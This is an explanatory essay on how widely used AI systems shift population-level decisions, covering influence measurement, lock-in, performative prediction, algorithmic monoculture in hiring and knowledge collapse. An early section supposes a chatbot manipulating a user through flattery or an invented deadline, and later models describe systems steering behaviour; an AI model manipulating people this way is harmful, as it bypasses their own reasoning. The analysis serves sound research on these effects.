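# How AI systems influence the decisions of whole populations, and why that influence is hard to see or undo

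## What it means for AI to influence a population's decisions

AI systems help people with a growing number of ordinary decisions, such as what to read, how to word a letter and whom to interview for a job. Researchers who study AI's influence on populations examine how these decisions, taken together, differ from the ones people would have made without the systems. They draw on economics, political science, psychology and computer science, and much of their work concerns effects that nobody planned. For example, a system may slant each answer only slightly, but if a billion people get answers with the same slant, opinion, language, science and institutions could shift.

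### Influence as a difference

Influence here means the difference between what people decide with an AI system present and what they would have decided without it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which of two pension funds to join, and joins the one it recommends. The chatbot influenced her decision only if she would have chosen differently without it. Influence in this sense can be good or bad, and nobody has to intend it.

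Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the system, so researchers estimate it from a comparison group or a model. They also have to decide what "without" means. Without the chatbot, the woman might have read a newspaper's table of funds, asked her brother-in-law, or set the form aside. Each alternative is a different counterfactual and so gives a different amount of influence.

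Persuasion is narrower than influence because it works by giving reasons. A chatbot persuades a woman choosing a fund if it points out that one charges lower fees and she weighs that. Manipulation bypasses that weighing, for example with flattery or an invented deadline. With delegation, she weighs nothing because she has told the system to choose a fund and sign her up. A list of true reasons that all favour one fund falls somewhere between persuasion and manipulation, and people disagree about where. Persuasion and delegation can both occur without influence, since an argument can fail and a delegate can pick exactly what its client would have picked. The chatbot can also influence her without any argument or trick, if it names one fund first and she stops reading there.

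An AI system has a lean when it tends to favour one of several defensible options. A lean becomes influence only if people's decisions follow it. The influence is cumulative if it grows as it is repeated, as more people are exposed to it, or as each change makes the next one easier.

### Four channels

AI systems can influence decisions by ranking options, giving advice, drafting text or making the choice themselves. Ranking affects people even when they haven't asked for an opinion. Someone searching for a plumber sees three firms at the top of the page, calls one of them, and probably never considers the firm in twentieth place. Advice is the familiar case, as when a man with a sore knee asks whether to see a doctor or wait a week. When a system drafts text, it can influence the recipient too. A tenant asks for a letter about a broken boiler and sends one more polite than she would have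 written, so her landlord is also responding to the system's wording. A shopping agent, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself, makes the choice for the person when it reorders the groceries and changes the brand of coffee. AI can also affect people who don't use it, as when a letting agency's software turns down an applicant who has never opened a chatbot.

AI's influence is easier to notice in some forms than in others. Advice is visible, and a sceptical reader can argue with it. A tenant who has an AI write a letter for her can read the draft, but she has no version of her own to compare it with. Few people scroll down to see what a ranking placed low, and someone who has an AI agent buy coffee may see only the coffee it chose.

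### The scale of use

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, reports that the company behind ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before, as Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two counts do not add up to 2.2 billion people, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and some people surely use both products.

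Many people also come across AI without looking for it. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that, according to Google, AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Other companies build Google's models into their own software, and their customers may not know whose model they are using. Rijo reports that traffic through this route more than quadrupled in a year.

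AI use is widespread and concentrated in a few assistants. The measurement firm Comscore, cited by Rijo, estimated that ChatGPT received 50% and Gemini 30% of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants in June 2026, though it did not disclose the size of its panels. A monoculture arises when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar systems and their errors coincide as a result. Concentration also means that one company's product decision can affect many people at once. On October 9, 2026, for example, Google withdrew two of the three Gemini models from free accounts without giving a reason on its help pages.

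These figures measure exposure. How many of those people decided anything differently is another matter, and a much harder one to establish.

### Why the influence is hard to see

Suppose a billion people would have split evenly on a yes-or-no question, but an assistant with a slight lean raises the share of yes answers to 51%. That shift of one percentage point (pp), the unit for a difference between two percentages, amounts to ten million people, more than enough to change the result of a close vote. Yet the net change is only one person in every hundred, and that person has no way of knowing that the assistant changed their answer.

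An experimenter who wanted to detect the shift would give the assistant to one random group, withhold it from another, and compare the answers. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.01² ≈ 39,200.

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, at which a test will show a difference one time in twenty when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of finding a difference of this size if it exists. The middle term is the spread of yes-or-no answers in the two groups, and 0.01 is the gap between the groups. So the study needs about 39,000 people in each group, or 78,000 in all.

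The gap enters the formula as a square, which is what makes small effects so expensive. Halve the shift and the experiment needs four times as many people. Run it with 1,000 people per group, a respectable size for a survey experiment, and it will reliably detect nothing smaller than about 6 pp. A null result from such a study is therefore quite compatible with ten million changed decisions. (Where answers fall along a scale, researchers often report effects in standard deviations, or SD, which compare a difference with the ordinary spread of answers. The shift here is 0.02 SD.)

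Once nearly everyone uses the system, even a very large study has trouble measuring its effect, because no unaffected group remains for comparison. The few people who still avoid AI differ from everyone else in age, work and outlook. Comparing the population with its own past mixes the system's effect with the effects of elections, prices and everything else that has changed. An experimenter can pay a random group to stop using the system for a month, but its members will still read messages the system drafted and talk to friends it advised. If that indirect exposure shifts their decisions by 0.6 percentage points while users' decisions shift by 1 point, the experiment will show a difference of only 0.4 points, which takes about 245,000 people in each group to detect.

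Averages can also hide how many people the assistant has influenced. If it moves 30 million people towards yes and 20 million towards no, the net shift is the same 1 pp as if it had moved only 10 million towards yes, but five times as many people have changed their answer. A comparison of averages will also miss homogenization, a fall in the variety of what different people write, think or choose. For example, tenants everywhere may start sending much the same letter while the average stays the same.

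### Why it can be hard to undo

An influence is reversible if, after someone withdraws or changes the system, it fades or people can undo it with acceptable effort and expense. Some influence should be easy to reverse. For example, the owner of the shopping agent can go back to the old coffee next week. Habits are likely to last longer, since someone who has asked a chatbot every question for three years will probably keep using one. Skills decay when people stop practising them, and people who started work with the system in place may never have learned them. Institutions also adapt to the system, so an office that has let go of the staff who read applications and redesigned its forms for software can't restore its old procedure just by switching the software off.

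Developers train new AI systems partly on text that people wrote with the help of earlier ones. If an earlier system's bias has altered that text, the new system may reproduce the bias. This kind of feedback loop, in which a system changes people's behaviour and its developer then trains or tunes it on the changed behaviour, could make an influence last after the model that began it is retired.

Lock-in is the persistence of a state after its cause has gone, because leaving it has become difficult or because nobody able to change it remains. Economists debated lock-in long before chatbots existed, and their standard example is the keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defines a path-dependent process as one in which events far in the past, including chance events, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early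 typewriter by trial and error so that its typebars would clash less often. E. Remington and Sons began manufacturing it in 1873 and all but completed the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs had no typebars, and one had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

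David's explanation depends on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Its inventors designed it for Remington's QWERTY layout, and a typewriter became worth more if typists knew its keys by heart. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists a reason to learn QWERTY, and each typist who learned it gave the next office a reason to buy one. Retraining typists was expensive, but changing a keyboard was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. AI may share this asymmetry. Google could change the models behind its free accounts in a day, but rebuilding a lost skill or a dismissed department would take longer.

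*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) showed that rational individual choices can add up to an inefficient outcome. In the model, two technologies compete and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. People arrive one at a time in random order, and half prefer each technology. Suppose a newcomer's own preference is worth 10 units to her, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds a tenth of a unit to its value. Once the technology she likes less is more than 100 adopters ahead, she chooses it anyway. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that from then on, every newcomer makes the same choice whatever her preference. Until that point, the lead moves randomly, like a running count of coin tosses, so chance decides which technology wins. *Competing Technologies, Increasing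 Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) added that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily change the result, and that people's expectations about what others will choose can make the lock-in worse.

How often this happens outside models is disputed. David conceded that one story could not establish how much of the world works this way. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, compared David's account with Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis's criticism of it. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) accepts that the past influences the future, which it considers hardly news, but disputes that people stay stuck with choices that no longer suit them. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds that the layout was close to the best available solution to a serious but temporary problem. That makes its origin look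 less accidental but doesn't explain why it outlived the problem. In a 2009 laboratory study, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they found none and concluded that the danger lay mostly in the minds of theorists.

That is a serious objection to the idea that people will put up indefinitely with something plainly worse. It has less force when an AI assistant favours one of several defensible options. A typist can find out with a stopwatch which keyboard is slower, but the assistant's users suffer no obvious loss that would prompt them to switch. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that early choices about training data and later constraints on a model can leave "foundational imprints" on its successors. Jedlička also expects some trends to branch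 or reverse because people will notice, organise and push back, as unions in the creative industries have done with strikes and collective bargaining over AI.

The effects of a technology are hard to see and hard to undo, so anyone trying to steer it faces what is now called Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in 1980. While a technology is still easy to change, people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. "Costly" here refers to remedying a decision that turns out to be mistaken. With AI, the technical part of the remedy may be easy, since a developer can replace a model overnight. But control also takes administrative capacity, legal authority and political support, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*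 points out, and a software update doesn't provide these.

Collingridge also described how planners can create the dependence they predict. In an energy example retold by Genus and Stirling, forecasters assume generous growth in demand, suppliers build for it, consumers adjust to the new supply, and the forecast comes true. An office that stops training staff because it expects to rely on AI could become dependent in the same way. Collingridge did not think such situations were hopeless. He recommended keeping several options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Critics have found his division of a technology's development into early and late stages too simple, because technology and society shape each other throughout.

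AI may make Collingridge's dilemma worse. He assumed that a technology's consequences become apparent with time, but a shift of 1 percentage point in people's decisions may never do so. The shift becomes important when the system spreads widely, but that spread also leaves too few non-users for the comparison that could reveal it.

### The kinds of evidence

No single method overcomes all of these problems. Researchers can use mathematical models to trace how small pushes might build up under stated assumptions, but they need other methods to test whether those assumptions hold. The models also provide a measure called performative power, which is how much an algorithm's operator can change a population's behaviour by changing the algorithm. No experiment can settle the largest question, whether people could permanently lose influence over their institutions, but researchers can address it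 with arguments about how those institutions work.

Short experiments show most clearly whether a system changes a particular decision within minutes or days. Experiments that switch a system on or off for weeks, such as one on the feed of the social network X, can test whether an effect persists in daily life and whether it continues after the system is removed. Records of use, published text and audits of model answers cover far more people, but they usually don't show what would have happened without the system. For instance, some researchers rate conversations for disempowerment potential, meaning how much an exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, but a high rating does not prove that it did. Case reports on institutions that handed decisions to software can show how a harm came about and whether anyone managed to reverse it, but not how common such cases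 are.

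## Mathematical models of how influence builds up

Researchers have modelled several ways that AI's influence can grow. A company may retrain a system on behaviour that the system has already changed. A system and its users may keep passing the same beliefs back and forth, treating them as new evidence each time. Or many people may come to rely on one system instead of their own judgment.

### Retraining on changed behaviour

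The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could not forecast an economy, because people act on an authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with this argument. A prediction is performative if it affects the thing it predicts. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it shows the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to it and fill it.

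In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon found a partial answer to Morgenstern. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, then at least one forecast will come true even though everyone has read it. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the outcome is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast and the outcome are equal.

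Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning in 2020. Write θ for the settings of a predictor and D(θ) for the data people generate once a company has put that predictor to use. Risk(θ, D) is the predictor's average error on data D. Textbook machine learning treats the data as fixed, but here they depend on θ. A company that retrains regularly fits each version to the behaviour that the previous version brought about:

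θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ))

Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes a day its viewers will watch, and promotes its videos more heavily when the prediction is high. Viewers watch for 10 minutes plus half of whatever number the site predicted. If the site predicts 40, they watch for 30 minutes. The site then retrains and predicts 30, so they watch for 25. Its next predictions are 25, 22.5 and 21.25. The predictions settle at 20, because viewers then watch for exactly 20 minutes. This is a stable point, meaning that the predictor is the best one for the data it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts the predictor. Without promotion these viewers would watch for 10 minutes, so the site has doubled their viewing, even though it retrained only to make its predictions accurate.

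A stable point may not be an optimum, which is the predictor with the smallest error on the data it produces. Suppose that promotion also makes viewers more alike, so that the variance of their watching time (the average squared distance from the mean) is 100 minus twice the prediction. At a prediction of 20, the average squared error is 60, all from variance. At a prediction of 24, viewers watch for 22 minutes on average, so the site is off by 2, which adds 4 to the squared error. But viewers are also easier to predict, with a variance of only 52, so the total falls to 56. Ordinary retraining would not keep the site at 24. After viewers watched for an average of 22 minutes, the site would predict 22, then 21, and drift back to 20.

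A company can reduce its prediction error by learning what people do or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Retraining only involves learning, although it changes people as a side effect. To steer people deliberately, a company has to know how they would respond to a predictor it has not yet used, which it can find out by experimenting on them.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved when retraining settles down. Their condition uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε is how far the data shift when the predictor changes by one unit. The number γ describes how sharply the error curves upwards as the settings move away from their best value, and β describes how strongly a change in the data changes the slope of the error. If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point θₛ, and after k rounds

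distance from θₛ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × starting distance

In the first version of the video example, ε is 0.5 and γ equals β, so the distance halves each time, from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5. If viewers instead added 1.2 minutes for every minute predicted, ε would exceed 1 and the predictions would keep rising, from 40 to 58 to 79.6 and beyond, until viewers had no time left to watch more.

The guarantee no longer holds if any of the conditions on ε, γ or β fails. The theorem does not cover chatbots, because the error of a large neural network does not curve neatly upwards from a single best setting. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the system stops changing, not that people are better off when it does.

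### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned the idea into a measure of how far a company could change a population's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the population and the sum runs over each person u in it. F is the set of changes the company could make. A person's behaviour is z(u) under the present algorithm and z_f(u) if the company makes change f, and dist is the distance between the two. E averages over chance. (Strictly, the definition uses a supremum, which also covers cases where the company can approach a largest value without reaching it.)

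Suppose z is the number of minutes of political video a person watches each day, and the company could make one of two changes. One would add 3 minutes for everybody. The other would add 8 minutes for half the viewers and subtract 8 for the rest. The second change would leave the average the same, but the company's performative power is 8 because increases and decreases both count as positive distances. The measure therefore captures opposite shifts that a comparison of averages would miss.

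Investigators can estimate performative power without defining the company's market or knowing its aims, which is why Hardt and colleagues propose it for competition law. The measured effect of any change the company could make is a lower bound on its power. For instance, researchers have estimated how many more clicks an item gets in the top slot of a page than in the one below. A site could swap the top two items for everyone, so its power is at least as large as the effect of that swap, provided that what one viewer sees does not affect what another does.

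The measure compares the present algorithm with other versions of it, so it captures influence relative to having no system at all only if F includes switching the system off. A company can have great performative power without using it, but a company with little has little reason to try steering. Hardt and colleagues proved that steering can reduce such a company's error by at most 4LP compared with ordinary learning, where L is how quickly the error can change as behaviour changes.

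They then asked what makes this power larger or smaller, using a simple market in which people adapt to an algorithm to get a good result from it. Suppose a video site's recommendation is worth $100 a month to a woman who makes videos, and another outlet would bring her $70. She will spend up to $30 a month reshaping her videos to suit the site's algorithm. If the other outlet raises its offer to $100, she will spend nothing. When the site applies one rule to everybody, some people already satisfy it and barely change, and others would have to change too much for it to be worthwhile. The site has the most power when it can tailor its rule to each person, because it can then get each one to change as much as she is willing to.

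Competition reduces each firm's performative power to zero in equilibrium when two firms offer perfect substitutes and people go to whichever treats them better. Neither firm could demand more of its users without losing them, or demand less without losing money. If the firms colluded, they would regain the power of a monopoly.

This reassuring result may not fully apply to AI assistants. In the model, people know how much they lose under each firm's rule, but users of an assistant with a slight lean may never see a reason to switch. Several companies' assistants could also share a lean without the companies agreeing on it. Their combined influence might then be large even though each company's performative power looked small, because performative power covers only what one company can change by itself.

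### Why feedback alone does not make influence permanent

In the basic version of performative prediction, people's behaviour depends only on the current predictor, whatever they saw before. If the video site went back to its old predictor, the old viewing habits would return, even after a thousand rounds of retraining. For influence to outlast the system, something outside the system has to preserve its effects.

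In a simple example, an invented population answers a question on a scale from 0 to 100, with an average of 50. In each round, an AI system pulls the average 20% of the way towards 70. If people form no habit, the average is 54 while the system is on and returns to 50 when it is off. In a second version of the example, people keep half of each round's shift, so the baseline, which is the average answer they would give without the system, moves by that amount.

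| Round | Baseline before | Answer with the system on | Baseline after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| 2 | 52 | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 57.04 | 55.42 |

If someone switches the system off after three rounds, the average stays at 55.42. If it stays on, the baseline after n rounds is 70 − 20 × 0.9ⁿ, which rises towards 70.

The example also shows how a study could underestimate the system's influence. An experimenter who measured answers just before and just after the switch-off would see a drop from 57.04 to 55.42 and estimate the influence at 1.62 points. Detecting the other 5.42 points would require a comparison group that had never used the system.

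So far the system's target has stayed at 70. Suppose instead that its developer retrains it after every round, so that its new target is whatever people last answered. Without habit, the target falls from 70 to 54, then to 50.8 and 50.16. The feedback loop wears the lean away, because people's own views keep pulling the system back. With habit, the target and the baseline meet at about 52.2 and stay there. The lasting shift is smaller than with a fixed lean, but harder to detect. The system now agrees perfectly with its users, and nothing in its current data shows that they started at 50. (A developer whose training method exaggerated the average answer could get the opposite result, with the lean growing each round.)

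All of this assumes that the habit never fades. If the baseline moved 10% of the way back to 50 in every round after the switch-off, more than half of the 5.42 points would be gone within seven rounds. The part that remains could be a routine, a lost skill or a changed preference, and these probably fade at different speeds. Researchers can only find those speeds by switching real systems off and measuring what happens afterwards.

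### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed that feedback could trap a whole population in a false belief, even without habit, if people mistake their own views for independent evidence. In the model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each person makes a new, imprecise measurement. The AI system combines everyone's current beliefs, with trust λ₁ in each person, and broadcasts the result. Each person then combines that result with their own measurements, with trust λ₂ in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking another's belief as seriously as one's own. The people never talk to one another, and none of them realises that the AI's answer already contains what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become overconfident, and the AI takes in their overconfident beliefs in the next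 round.

The outcome depends on how much an echo grows or shrinks in one round trip between people and the AI. The factor λ₁ scales a person's confidence as it passes to the AI, and λ₂ scales it as it passes back to N − 1 people, so a full trip multiplies it by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If that product is 0.9, each echo is weaker than the last, new measurements come to outweigh the echoes, and everyone converges on the truth. If it is 1.1, the echo grows by 10% on every trip, while each round of new measurements adds only a fixed amount of evidence. The group then becomes ever more certain of a value that depends too heavily on its early measurement errors. Qiu and colleagues proved that people's estimates converge to the truth with probability 1 when the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 when it is larger.

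With 100 people, lock-in occurs if both degrees of trust exceed 0.1. With a billion users, lock-in looks almost unavoidable, but that depends on how the AI combines their beliefs. If it adds them up as if they came from a billion independent witnesses, its certainty grows enormously. If it averages them, λ₁ is about one divided by the number of users and the product shrinks to roughly λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows. They leave open how fact-checking, or knowledge an AI gains without human help, would change the result.

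Their simulations used opinions instead of numbers. The language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people who held views taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that summarised all their views and passed the summary back to them. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority. Over 200 rounds, opinions became much less varied, and on all four topics the group ended up near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened in repeated runs and with different starting opinions. But the simulated people received no new facts and ran on the same model as the authority, so they may have agreed with it more readily than real people would.

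Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. To measure diversity, they picked random pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch that contained both. Larger branches indicate more diverse messages. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

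The researchers reasoned that if feedback was reducing diversity, it should fall faster once the website switched to a GPT version trained on newer human data. They looked for a sudden change in the trend on the date of each switch, since most other causes change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Other measures gave mixed results for one of the three. Over the year, diversity in moral, political and religious concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

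A new version can also change who uses a product. If it attracted people with similar interests, diversity could fall without anybody changing their mind. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages before and after the switches, controlling for language, time and how long the person had been using the site. All six versions of this analysis pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

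This comparison accounts for newcomers reasonably well, at least among heavy users. It doesn't account for people who stay but start using the product for something else, for example because they have moved some of their questions to a competitor. It also can't separate the effect of training on newer human data from the effects of other differences between two versions. A chatbot that gives longer or blander answers will get different follow-up questions, whatever its developer trained it on. Nobody kept a random group of users on the old version. What people type into a chatbot is also an imperfect guide to what they believe, and a fall in diversity is very different from a false belief that nobody can dislodge. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest a randomized trial in which a browser extension alters the chatbot's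 answers for some users.

A later model supports the idea that the speed of the loop matters. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues modeled an AI system that pools people's beliefs and feeds them back. Its developer can choose training weights that reliably help people learn across a wide range of conditions only if the system updates slowly enough. Several local systems, each trained on one community or topic, improved learning in every environment the researchers considered, and replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one subject.

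### When everyone relies on the same system

A single system can also do harm without any feedback, because everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. Suppose a well-qualified man applies to five employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject him once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). If they all use the same screening system, all five reject him once in ten cases.

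The average error rate is the same either way, so an employer that checked only its own error rate would see no difference. Among 100,000 good applicants, the five employers make about 50,000 wrongful rejections in both cases. With independent errors, roughly 41,000 people are wrongly rejected at least once, and only one is wrongly rejected by all five employers. With the shared system, all five wrongly reject the same 10,000 people, and the other 90,000 are never wrongly rejected.

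The example fits a pass-or-fail screen, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that it does not fit employers that fill a fixed number of jobs from a ranking. The first of these employers takes the top candidate, the next takes the best of those left, and a person whom one employer passes over may still get a job with another. If there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten go without work however the employers rank them, though sharing an algorithm affects which ten.

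*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics scored the results with algorithms trained to pick out people who played like a client's current employees in the same role. Some positions shared an algorithm. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed the screen for all ten. By a rough estimate, that figure would have been about 0.02% if every position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants. The paper's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, is also well below the observed rate. In a simulation where people applied more widely, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

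Some of the people who failed every screen may have been unsuited to the work, but Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of suitability. They compared their data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, where rejections looked independent. But those researchers had made the invented applicants about equally appealing, so firms had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ, and even human judges working separately would agree about some of them. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the extra overlap came from sharing a vendor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing different simulated employers on the same applicants. Somewhat more applicants got no interviews when all the employers used models from one company, or all used the latest models,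 than when they used a random mixture.

Sharing a system can even make employers worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Under certain conditions, each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. This result is a version of Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

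When two firms hire from the same algorithm's ranking, the firm that picks second gets the algorithm's second choice, including any mistake in it, whereas a separate evaluator would assess the remaining candidates independently. This disadvantage can cancel out the benefit of the algorithm's greater accuracy. Suppose both firms start with human evaluators, and the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between adopting it and keeping its own evaluator. When one firm switches, the other sometimes picks after a rival that is more likely to have taken the best candidate, so its average hire gets worse. It then switches too, which by assumption leaves it no better off. The firms are now in identical positions, so both are worse off than when they started. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm has a positive reason to switch,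 and both still end up worse off.

The paradox needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list. Second, a firm that picks second must do better when the firm that picks first is less accurate. Both conditions hold in some standard models of ranking and fail in others. In one common model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. If the algorithm is far more accurate than people, both firms gain from using it. The losses can be small. In an example with three candidates, the quality of hires fell by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average quality of each firm's hire fell from about 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1.

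*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on how much value is lost when each firm chooses its advice selfishly, for any number of firms and sources of advice. (This Kleinberg is Robert; the author of the 2021 paper is Jon.) The total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable with the advice available. The guarantee requires that no candidate has negative value to a firm, and that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If a source's bias violates the second condition badly enough, the loss has no limit. Kleinberg and colleagues find the result reassuring, though it means up to half of the achievable value could still be lost. Both papers measure only the value that employers get, so neither counts the harm to someone every employer rejects.

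*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents a preliminary model that combines shared errors with fading skills. In the model, people who hand their reasoning to AI gradually lose the ability to check it. They judge the risk by how often they have seen AI fail, so they rely on it more during quiet periods, just as they become less able to cope without it. Danger could therefore build up while everything appears to be going well, and when a widely used system does fail, it fails for everyone at once. Reliance spirals in large part because Meng assumes that gaps in people's understanding compound faster than their abilities naturally decline.

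### Knowledge collapse

The best-known model of what people might lose by relying on AI comes from Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. It distinguishes general knowledge, which a community shares, such as how diseases work, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. When people make an effort to learn, they gain context-specific knowledge for themselves and add a little to general knowledge. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own software, and if she posts the solution, she also helps strangers. She gets almost none of that wider benefit, so it doesn't affect how hard she works.

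AI enters as a source of context-specific advice. The better the advice, the less a person gains from working things out, so people make less effort and the common stock receives less. Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely it describes the world. From one generation to the next it changes according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

where e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how much the world changes in the meantime. Effort adds to the stock, and change makes part of it out of date.

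Whether the stock can disappear depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that total collapse can become a trap only if this elasticity is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third.

The number comes from comparing two quantities when X is close to zero: the effort needed to maintain the stock and the effort people make. The effort needed is proportional to X². The reward for learning is proportional to the square root of X, because advice about one's own case is worth less to someone who understands little, so the effort people make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of its previous level. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort falls only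 to a half, which is more than enough for the stock to recover. With an elasticity of 5, it falls to about 18%, which is too little, and the stock shrinks further.

Above an elasticity of 4, a community's general knowledge can have a tipping point. Knowledge that starts above that point settles at a high level, and knowledge that starts below it falls to zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy, knowledge falls to zero wherever it starts. Below an elasticity of 4, general knowledge does not collapse in this way, but more accurate AI still reduces it.

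Better AI advice helps people now but reduces the collective knowledge they will need later, so welfare can rise with AI's accuracy up to a point and then fall. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for a general audience, draws a drastic policy from this: a moratorium on AI agents until knowledge has recovered past the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. A milder remedy, which always makes people better off in the model, is to help them pool what they learn, for example through public forums and open repositories.

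The model's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. This is plausible for a doctor who has to interpret a recommendation, but less plausible for a patient, who can benefit from the right pill without knowing any pharmacology, or for someone who has an AI agent carry out the whole task.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that people who learn less may leave less knowledge for others, but dispute that collapse is likely. They argue that it happens only if people sharply cut the effort they put into learning, and that nobody has measured whether they do. Doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because a machine gives good answers, but someone who wants a quick fix for a spreadsheet might well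 stop. An average for the whole economy would therefore be a poor guide to how either group behaves.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself. AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, for instance, are available to every biologist. If AI adds enough to the stock of general knowledge, or makes it easier for people to write up and share what they find, the stock can grow even while people make less effort. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this objection in an extension of their model where AI generates knowledge without human help. In that extension, some general knowledge always survives, but AI still erodes the stock unless its own contribution is very large. In fields where AI already makes discoveries, its effect on the stock therefore depends on whether it adds more knowledge than people would have produced with the effort they no longer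 make.

The evidence so far fits more than one explanation. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. Programmers may be producing less shared knowledge, or they may be having the same discussions in private. They may also be spending the time they save on harder problems and publishing those solutions instead.

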